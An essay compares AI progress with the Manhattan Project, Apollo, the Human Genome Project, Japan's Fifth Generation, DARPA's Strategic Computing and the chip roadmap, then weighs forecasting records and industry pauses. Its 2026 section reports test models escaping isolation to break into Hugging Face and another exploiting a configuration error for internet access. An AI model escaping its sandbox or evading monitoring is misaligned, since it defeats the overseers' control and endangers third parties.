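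The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 with the single purpose of building an atomic bomb, under a single manager, General Leslie Groves of the US Army. The physics was so new that nobody knew which way of making the explosive material would work. The project therefore made both enriched uranium, in Tennessee, and plutonium, in Washington state, as Deborah Stine explains in a 2009 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

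The project also tried rival ways of enriching uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the lighter form that a bomb needs, and the two forms are hard to separate because they are almost identical chemically. Scientists tried magnets, porous barriers that let the lighter gas through slightly faster, heat, and centrifuges. The project dropped the centrifuges in late 1942 and built plants for the other three methods. No single plant could enrich enough uranium in time, so in 1945 engineers ran the three in series, each enriching the output of the one before. The bomb's designers also had to change course in 1944, when they found that their simplest design would not work with plutonium and switched to one that squeezes the metal with explosives.

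This duplication was expensive. The project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times an early estimate of its costs to 1944. Congressional leaders approved the money while knowing almost nothing about its use, an arrangement that would be hard to repeat in peacetime.

Apollo needed fewer competing approaches. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. Engineers at the space agency NASA compared three options. One enormous rocket could fly straight there, several rockets could deliver parts for assembly in Earth orbit, or a small lander could descend from a ship circling the Moon. NASA chose the lander in 1962 and built only that. It could choose before building any of them because engineers can calculate orbits and fuel loads. AI developers can similarly forecast the error of a larger model, but for new methods they are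 closer to Groves's position and have to build several to find out which works.

Stine compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal research on energy technology, which cost more in total than Apollo ($118 billion over 35 years, compared with $98 billion over 14, in 2008 prices) and achieved less. Energy research, she says, had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to appeal to private buyers, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* describes a 2010 paper in the journal *Research Policy* that makes the same point about customers.

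By these criteria, AI resembles energy research more than it resembles Apollo, since its developers pursue many goals and sell to millions of people. But those customers have helped AI, because they began paying soon after ChatGPT appeared and their money funded further development, whereas NASA earned no revenue from one Moon landing to spend on the next.

### The human genome and a private rival

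The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. James Watson, and later Francis Collins, led the work at the US National Institutes of Health. The US Department of Energy, Britain's Wellcome Trust and laboratories in several other countries also took part.

Machines could read only several hundred letters of DNA at a time, so scientists had to break the genome into overlapping fragments, read them and fit them together. The public project first placed large pieces on a map of the genome and then broke up each piece separately. This was slow, but it reduced the risk of joining fragments from different places that looked alike. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines founded Celera, a company that planned to skip the map, shred the whole genome at once, assemble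 the fragments by computer, and finish in three years for at most a tenth of the money.

The public project responded by buying many of the same new machines, concentrating the work in a few large centres and bringing its rough draft forward to 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together that June. Celera had used the public project's data, which it posted online every day, and scientists still disagree about whether Celera's method would have worked without that data. The public project declared the genome complete in April 2003, two years early and within budget, although about 8 per cent of it remained unsequenced until 2022.

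Competition from Celera, a private company, changed the schedule of the publicly funded Human Genome Project but not its goal. Both sides could agree on what a finished genome was, so they competed mostly on speed and method. AI companies have no agreed end point, and one company's success can change what the others are trying to build, as happened when reasoning models appeared.

### What Japan's Fifth Generation project planned

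Computer engineers used to define generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips with ever more circuits. In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began planning a fifth generation, which would be defined by what its computers did. Kahaner (1993) reports in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* that a committee met well over a hundred times before settling on computers that would reason from stored knowledge. The ministry also wanted Japan to contribute original work instead of catching up with other countries. Shapiro (1992) recalled in *Report* that one aim was to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

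Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project started in 1982 with a new research centre, ICOT, led by Kazuhiro Fuchi and staffed by engineers on loan from the country's big computer makers. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype. The prototype was to have about a thousand processors working together and perform between 100 million and one billion logical inferences a second.

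A logical inference is one step of reasoning in a program made of facts and rules. A programmer using Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, might state that Anna is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Clara, and add the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks for Clara's grandparents, the computer searches the facts and rules until it finds Anna, without the programmer having to specify how to search. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* made this style of programming the link between the new hardware and all the software that would run on it. Because different processors could in principle explore different rules at the same time, the committee expected logic programming to suit parallel machines.

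Prolog suited parallel computers less well than ICOT had hoped. It tries rules in order and backs up when one fails, and Kahaner's summary calls its lack of any way to run processes side by side a serious problem. ICOT therefore designed new languages that use what *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) calls committed choice. Each rule begins with a short test, and the computer commits to the first rule whose test succeeds. This made it much easier to keep many processors busy, but the computer no longer went back to try other rules, so programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive.

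By 1992 ICOT's parallel machine could perform 100 million inferences a second, according to the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, one of several reviews that foreign scientists wrote as the project closed. That speed was at the bottom of the range planned ten years earlier, and the reviewer called it a superb result.

### Why ordinary machines overtook it

Hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines. Tech Monitor reported when the programme ended that most of the participating companies had built single prototypes and never put them into production. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, but much of it ran only on ICOT's own computers.

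The underlying difficulty was timing. Suppose a special machine runs logic programs five times as fast as an ordinary one, but takes four years to design and build. If ordinary processors improve by 50 per cent a year, they will be 1.5⁴, or about five, times as fast by the time the special machine is ready, so it will have lost its advantage. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, found that this had already happened to ICOT's single-processor workstations, which advanced commercial chips now equalled or beat even at running Prolog. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to ICOT's large machine if someone ported its software to them.

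Specialisation did help, according to Bibel (1992) in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, but general-purpose machines improved fast enough to make up for it. This was in large part because ordinary processors had millions of buyers, whose purchases paid for the next design. Processors built for one language attracted less money and fewer resources, according to *Report on ICOT*. Graphics chips later avoided this problem because people bought them to play video games.

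The reviewers were mostly friendly to logic programming, and some had worked with ICOT, so their criticism of the hardware deserves more weight than their praise for the idea. Tick, a former visiting researcher at ICOT, noted in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the uncompetitive hardware the main failure. The vision looks less successful in light of later AI. Even with faster inference, people would still have had to write down the knowledge, whereas the systems that now answer questions in ordinary language learned from text.

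The fixed length of Japan's Fifth Generation project made it harder to change direction. Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* called setting the period in advance extremely "counter-creative". A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, suggested that Japan's ability to stick to a plan had become a liability, because the path that seemed wise in 1982 no longer matched the computer industry's direction.

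The Fifth Generation Computer project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Tokyo Weekender counts 382 patents and about 100 free software packages from the project. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits it with speeding up work on parallel logic languages elsewhere. A two-year follow-on project moved ICOT's programming system to ordinary computers running Unix. Starting on those computers would have been cheaper. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost of the whole effort at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

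### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Fear of the Japanese project helped win money for an American one. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, spent an extra $1 billion in pursuit of machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account. DARPA commissioned the history but argued with Roland and Shiman over who would control its conclusions, and withdrew its support before the book was finished. They never got complete access to DARPA's records, but they were free to criticise the agency.

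Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would lead to better computers, which would run better AI software, and intelligent machines would emerge at the top. He thought research was too unpredictable to promise particular products. His superior, Robert Cooper, had to persuade Congress and the armed forces, and wanted products with dates. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes Cooper's success in selling the programme largely to his willingness to name specific products and dates.

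The plan of October 1983 reversed the pyramid's logic. Military applications would now set the requirements for the AI software, which would set those for the computers, and so on down to the chips. DARPA chose one application for each service: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, plan its own route and report what it saw. DARPA calculated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Computers of the time ran 30 to 40 million, so the plan required a computer 250 to more than 3,000 times faster and small enough to fit on board.

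The people designing the vehicle had to rely on inventions that did not yet exist. If they waited for the research, they would miss their deadlines, but if they used equipment already on sale, their work would hardly draw on the research. Roland and Shiman think the plan never solved this problem.

Public demonstrations made the problem worse. The contractor, Martin Marietta, first showed the vehicle following a road in May 1985, and DARPA then added extra yearly reviews. The vision system was easily confused by shadows, by dirt on the tarmac and, in autumn, by low sunlight glinting off pebbles in the road. Because another demonstration was always approaching, Martin's engineers chose methods that would pass it. One program worked only on flat ground, and another, for avoiding obstacles, worked so narrowly that the company could not test it in a car park. Before one demonstration the engineers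 ran more than 400 tests in two months, which left little time for university researchers to try riskier ideas on the vehicle. Because the targets rewarded speed, Martin also neglected questions that were best studied slowly.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University feared that they were becoming subcontractors for a show. With backing from another DARPA manager, they proposed a cheaper vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a student there, used simulated pictures of roads to train a small neural network that could steer Navlab from camera images. In later work he trained it on examples of a person driving. This approach, which later prevailed, was developed in a side project that had no public demonstrations to prepare for. DARPA cancelled Martin's vehicle, while Navlab and its successors continued for years.

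Managers also kept changing the plan. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had overseen its writing, all left within months of one another in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts in ten years to impose a management scheme, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted several of them. By the early 1990s DARPA was concentrating on a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second and had quietly given up on machine intelligence.

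The initiative's technical results were mixed. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their goals, and the Navy received two useful planning systems. Roland and Shiman repeat supporters' claim that a logistics program used in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything the initiative had spent on AI, but they give no accounting. Computer vision did worst, along with expert systems, which apply written rules to a specialised problem. DARPA proved that computers with thousands of processors could work, but they were very hard to program. Thinking Machines, one of the makers DARPA favoured, went bankrupt in 1994, and *1995 Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives* (1996) lists several other casualties in the same small market.

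DARPA's programme funded computers with thousands of processors, but the AI software it funded was mostly rule-based and ran as a sequence of steps, so the extra processors helped it little. Neural networks could have made good use of that many processors, and twenty years later they did so on graphics chips.

### The chip industry's shared roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. At first the trend only described what companies were doing, but from 1992, when the US Semiconductor Industry Association drew up its first shared roadmap, the industry also used it as a schedule.

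Chip makers needed a schedule because none of them could develop a new generation of chips alone. Each generation requires finer lenses to project the circuit pattern, new light-sensitive coatings, cleaner materials and better instruments for finding faults, and separate companies make each of these. A lens maker that is ready three years before the coating maker has to wait that long for sales. Engineers from rival chip makers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories therefore agreed on targets and deadlines for each part, covering about 15 years. Each generation usually shrank the width of features to 0.7 times the previous size. Since 0.7² is about a half, twice as many transistors would fit in the same area.

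The tables in the roadmap marked requirements with no known solution in red and used other colours for those that engineers could already meet. Suppliers and universities could therefore see which problems needed solving within a few years. Nobody ordered them to work on these problems, and companies still kept their own methods secret. Sematech, a consortium that the industry and the US government had set up in 1987, paid for some of the common research.

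Competition then made the roadmap's dates earlier. A company that kept to the roadmap would only match its competitors, so the leaders aimed to be early, and the next edition's dates reflected their faster pace. The 1994 edition gave 2001 as the expected date for 0.18-micrometre features, and the 1997 edition moved it up to 1999. Moore later said his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

However, physical limits made some targets unattainable. The 2001 edition of the roadmap, which was by then international, forecast that chip clock speeds would pass 20 gigahertz by 2016. Heat stopped the rise within a few years, and the processors in ordinary computers stayed at around 4 or 5 gigahertz. The last edition came out in 2016, when only four companies were still making the most advanced chips and had less need for an industry-wide schedule.

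AI benefited directly from this coordination, two decades of which produced the gaming cards that trained AlexNet in 2012. Cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute since then. The chip roadmap was the most successful of the three computing plans, and it never specified what the chips were for. AI has no equivalent roadmap. Nvidia announces its future chips years ahead so that data-centre builders can prepare, but no association of AI developers sets dates for the next model.

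### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Goal fixed in advance | Director | Funder | Deadline | Peak yearly spending, share of national output | Competing routes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | Leslie Groves | US government | As soon as possible | 0.4% | Two materials, three enrichment plants | Bombs in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | A Moon landing | Heads of NASA | US government | End of 1969 | 0.4% | Three on paper, one built | Landing in July 1969 |
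| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | The full DNA sequence | James Watson, then Francis Collins, for the main US part | Governments and a charity | 2005 | 0.004% | One public, one private | Declared complete in 2003 |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | A parallel reasoning computer | Kazuhiro Fuchi | Japanese government | Ten years, later eleven | 0.002% | Several machines, one style of programming | Working prototypes, no market |
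| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence, three military systems | A succession of DARPA managers | US government | Ten years, with dated demonstrations | 0.002% | Several computer designs, two kinds of vehicle | Useful parts, main goal dropped |
| Chip roadmap, 1992–2016 | Smaller features by set dates | Committees | Member companies, with some public money | One for each generation | No central budget | Several for each problem | Density targets met for years, clock speeds missed |
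| AI, since 2012 | None shared | None | Investors, companies, customers and governments | Only companies' own | 0.6% of world output, or 2.3% of US output | Dozens of laboratories | Rapid progress, no agreed end |

The shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from Stine. The others are approximate yearly budgets divided by national output at the time, so they show only the order of magnitude. The figure for Strategic Computing uses its average yearly budget.

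Rival routes appear in every row of the table, so competing approaches alone don't show that a technology developed without a plan. Groves chose the routes for enriching uranium, paid for them all and could combine them when each fell short. Nobody has that authority over AI, so if one laboratory has half of a solution and a rival has the other half, they may never combine them, or may do so only when an employee changes jobs.

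The results of the two state computing programmes are also weaker evidence against planning than they seem, because each programme spent, as a share of national output, about a two-hundredth as much as Apollo. A much larger budget might have funded more competing approaches, including neural networks, or it might only have funded more work on the wrong machines.

### How AI spending compares with Apollo's

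Econlib compares today's AI investment with the Manhattan Project, citing a remark attributed to the physicist Niels Bohr that building the bomb would mean turning the whole country into a factory. Econlib estimated that private AI investment in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year, about 0.3 per cent of US output and slightly below the Manhattan Project's peak share. The companies' actual plans for 2026 were several times larger than that estimate.

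Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720–740 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets that year. This is about 2.3 per cent of annual US output of roughly $32 trillion, nearly six times the peak share of either government programme. But the companies build and sell all over the world, and their spending is about 0.6 per cent of world output of roughly $120 trillion.

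Neither figure isolates AI, because the total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If we assume that three quarters of it was for AI, and that three quarters of that was in the United States, US spending on AI would be about $410 billion, or 1.3 per cent of US output. It would fall to Apollo's 0.4 per cent only if less than a fifth of the companies' spending went to AI in the United States, which is unlikely given how much of it pays for chips and data centres. The total also leaves out smaller builders and most of what AI developers pay their staff.

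The purposes differ even more than the amounts. NASA spent its money to reach the Moon, and little of what it built could earn money afterwards. A data centre, by contrast, may be used for most of its working life to answer paying customers' questions. A narrower comparison would count only spending on the development of new models. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025, about $9 billion, was 0.03 per cent of US output. Ten companies spending that much would together still fall short of Apollo's share.

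AI's full build-out is therefore larger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, but the research within it is probably smaller. The full build-out matters for assessing the strain on power grids and capital markets, while research spending is a fairer measure of how hard people are trying to invent better AI.

### Governments that want an Apollo for AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence. A year later President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, runs the mission under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science. The mission is meant to connect the department's supercomputers, scientific data and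 automated laboratories so that AI systems can help with research, and to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

Genesis spent its first three months mostly on preparation. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced about $320 million of funding and published a list of 26 scientific challenges. That sum is about 0.001 per cent of US output, one four-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. The order required a first demonstration on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. As with Strategic Computing, a demonstration can show that the parts work together, but not that scientists are discovering more. The main goal, doubling scientific productivity, is even harder to check because researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

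Genesis invokes the Manhattan Project, but the most important difference for this comparison is that private companies had already developed the leading AI models, and the government is arranging to use them. Genesis has a director and a deadline for its own platform but does not direct the companies' research.

China's State Council set targets for the country's AI industry in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017. China was to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and one trillion by 2030. Ministries picked companies to lead particular fields, such as Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging, and local governments competed to offer subsidies.

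Official estimates of China's core AI industry in 2024 ranged from about 700 billion to 900 billion yuan, well above the plan's target for 2025. The estimates vary because officials have to decide which companies count as AI, and this discretion also makes the target easier to meet. Chinese laboratories have released some of the world's strongest open-weight models, which is better evidence that the country has kept pace.

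It is less clear how much the plan caused. DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025, was not among the companies that ministries had chosen to lead. A hedge fund owned by its founder funded the company. DeepSeek probably benefited from universities and an industry that the state had supported for years, which is consistent with a plan that encouraged many competitors at once. The plan had also called for breakthroughs in China's own AI chips, but seven years later DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia chips.

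## Tests that separate an evolved course from a designed one

DeepSeek's success is consistent both with China's plan having worked and with the plan having hardly mattered. Results alone rarely settle such disputes, but the two views of AI progress lead to different predictions on three points. If a few people designed its course, they should have foreseen it, the main advances should have depended on them, and their decisions should be able to change its pace. If the course evolved, forecasts should have missed many of the important steps, rivals should have been close to the same advances, and one actor's decision should make little difference to overall progress.

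### The forecasting contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Each question carried a prize pool of $5,000. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems from his research group, on which the best system then scored 6.9 per cent. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

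| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, actions in video | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, images altered to mislead | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had thought scores as high as those reached on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. They had expected scores on MATH to pass 50 per cent by 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast. He also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which put the chance of a score above 50.3 per cent by 2026 at only about one in four.

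The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model, and appeared on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had appeared a day later, the record on the due date would have been around 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

Forecasting became easier once Minerva's results had shown what was possible. Steinhardt registered predictions for 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Most of the sources of improvement he had listed contributed. The forecasting site Metaculus was slightly more accurate than he was, though two questions are little evidence. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in an earlier tournament on AI progress.

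### Later forecasts

A larger tournament in 2022 included both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts assigned probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the scores that AI later reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. The superforecasters assigned 9, 7 and 20 per cent. If the three results had been independent, even the experts' figures would have implied only about a one in 43 chance of all three happening. But all three depended on better language models, so they should be counted as closer to one surprise than three.

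By 2025, short-range forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with end-of-year scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

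The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The great majority of the panel's forecasts still fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. In spring 2026, one model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80 per cent success. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that this was already within the range the panel had predicted for the end of 2026, more than seven months later.

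Forecasts of a particular ability can fail even when the general trend is familiar. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a forecast, made with 80 per cent confidence, that AI without special help would still be unable to play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after months of play, and in June a newer Claude model finished a similar game in about 50 hours.

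Nearly all these contests tested outsiders, who may be surprised by things a laboratory already knows. One participant commented under Steinhardt's second article that he had skipped a question on MMLU because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. But knowing a model's score early is different from predicting it before training. The best record of insiders' foresight is still OpenAI's emails from 2017, which were right about the need for computing power but wrong about most other things.

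### Why total error is easier to predict than abilities

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's average error from much smaller models without knowing what GPT-4 would be able to do. Similarly, an insurer can predict how many of its customers will die next year but not which ones.

Suppose a language model can learn 1,000 separate skills, each of which would lower its error by the same small amount, and a larger training run has an even chance of teaching it each one. On average it will learn 500. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16, so the total will almost always lie between 450 and 550. The developer can therefore forecast the fall in error quite accurately, but has only an even chance of correctly guessing whether the model will learn a particular skill, such as chemistry or chess. Real skills depend on one another and differ in how much they lower the error, which makes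 the total harder to predict than in this example, but averaging still hides much of the uncertainty about individual skills.

Researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples, including arithmetic and unscrambling words.

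Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of the jumps. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a four-digit answer right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 6 to 24 to 66 per cent. A test that gives credit only for the whole answer will show little at first and then a steep rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement was smooth. On one large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

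Changing the scoring method does not remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found several tests on which, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing until their pre-training error fell below a certain point. Customers also often need the whole answer to be right. For example, an accountant can't use a total with only three of its four digits correct. Developers can use partial scores to forecast how often a model will get the whole total right, but only if they have thought to measure that skill.

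Many benchmark scores also rise steeply for the simpler reason that laboratories train their models towards popular benchmarks, as Interconnects describes. Predicting a score therefore partly means predicting where laboratories will direct their effort. Steering towards abilities they can already name and measure is a limited kind of design. It helps explain why forecasters did better in 2025, when they knew both the method and the targets, than in 2021.

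### Discoveries with more than one discoverer

If several people are close to a discovery, losing any one of them delays it only a little. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton described a study he had done with Elinor Barber of 264 discoveries that more than one scientist had made independently. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51 and four in 17. Merton argued that such multiples are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would also have been multiples if rivals had not dropped their work after reading that someone else had finished.

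The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed in 1963 that luck would produce similar proportions of double and triple discoveries. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Two men would reach for the same apple in about 184 cases and three in about 61, while about 368 apples would go untouched. So multiples are good evidence that many people can reach the same discoveries, but weak evidence that any given discovery was bound to happen when it did.

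The first reasoning models look like a multiple.

| Company | First reasoning model open to users | Date | Days after OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

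OpenAI's rivals had some help, however. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning but announced that its scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Every other laboratory then knew that the approach was worth a large experiment, which is often the most expensive thing to find out. OpenAI later claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on its models' output.

Work that predates o1 is better evidence of independent discovery. DeepSeek published its method of comparing a group of solutions to the same problem in February 2024, seven months before o1. In January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described similar training methods on the same day. Neither could have copied the other's report, though both knew of o1. Without OpenAI, several laboratories would probably have built reasoning models within a year or so, but the delay would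 have been longer than the gaps of two to five months in the table.

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022, both before OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. Others could have built a chatbot, and OpenAI's contribution was deciding to release one. That decision set off the spending that followed, so it may have changed the pace of AI progress more than the underlying invention did.

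### Changes of leader and the lag of open models

By the Epoch scores given earlier, OpenAI lost the lead to Anthropic in June 2024 and had regained it by December. Anthropic edged ahead again in June 2026, OpenAI's Astra passed it in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 provisionally took the lead in November. Some of these leads are too small to be certain. Claude Fable 5 led by 0.8 points in June, but the uncertainty interval for its score was over six points wide. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equaled about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

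Amodei has said that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that freely downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. The practical lag is probably longer, since some developers of open models tune them more heavily to benchmarks.

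A short lag between leader and followers doesn't show that the followers could have led. They can read papers, hire staff and train on a leader's output, which Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing. Nor is the lag always short, since rivals needed about a year to match GPT-4, much longer than they needed for o1. By 2026, losing any one company would probably have delayed the frontier by months, but losing the people who first paid for very large language models, around 2020, might have delayed it by years. The speed at which later followers caught up doesn't rule that out.

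### What export controls changed

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese buyers. It did arithmetic about as fast as the banned H100, but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. A year later the United States banned the H800 as well.

DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s. The slow links between these chips matter because a large model is spread over many chips, which have to wait for one another's results. DeepSeek reserved part of each chip's processing capacity for communication and scheduled transfers during calculations, so the chips spent less time idle. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared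 with about 31 million for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which DeepSeek's model matched or beat on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

The export controls explain only part of DeepSeek's efficiency, and they still limited its research. DeepSeek did some of its engineering to work around the H800's slow links. But activating only part of a model saves money on any chip, and DeepSeek had reason to economise anyway because it had far less to spend than OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. With more chips, his researchers could have run more experiments using the same efficient methods.

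The export controls show that a state can make one input scarce for a foreign industry. The United States could not choose how Chinese engineers would respond, or stop American developers from learning from the methods DeepSeek published. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the controls, because Chinese companies also had less money. Amodei wants to keep the controls, and he has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese rivals.

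### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian report, adds that smaller experiments continued. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

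In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to break out and OpenAI repaired the faults they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

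Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety work fell behind. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

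These decisions are clear evidence that a company can stop its own largest runs at short notice. Their effect on the field is much harder to see. The companies did not stop completely, and at 14 points a year, even a complete stop would reduce growth in the Epoch index by only 0.4 points if it lasted 11 days and 1.6 points if it lasted six weeks. Both figures are well inside the uncertainty for a single model.

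Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the run's original date, and that it released new Claude models in September and November while calling for a slower pace. The article accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

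### The call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He proposed giving outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and seeking agreement with China. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

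The companies found it much easier to agree in public than to set a common limit. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. Competition law is another, since companies may break it by agreeing to hold back a product. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. That same autumn, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the finding mostly covers work begun before the call, so it cannot show that the call failed.

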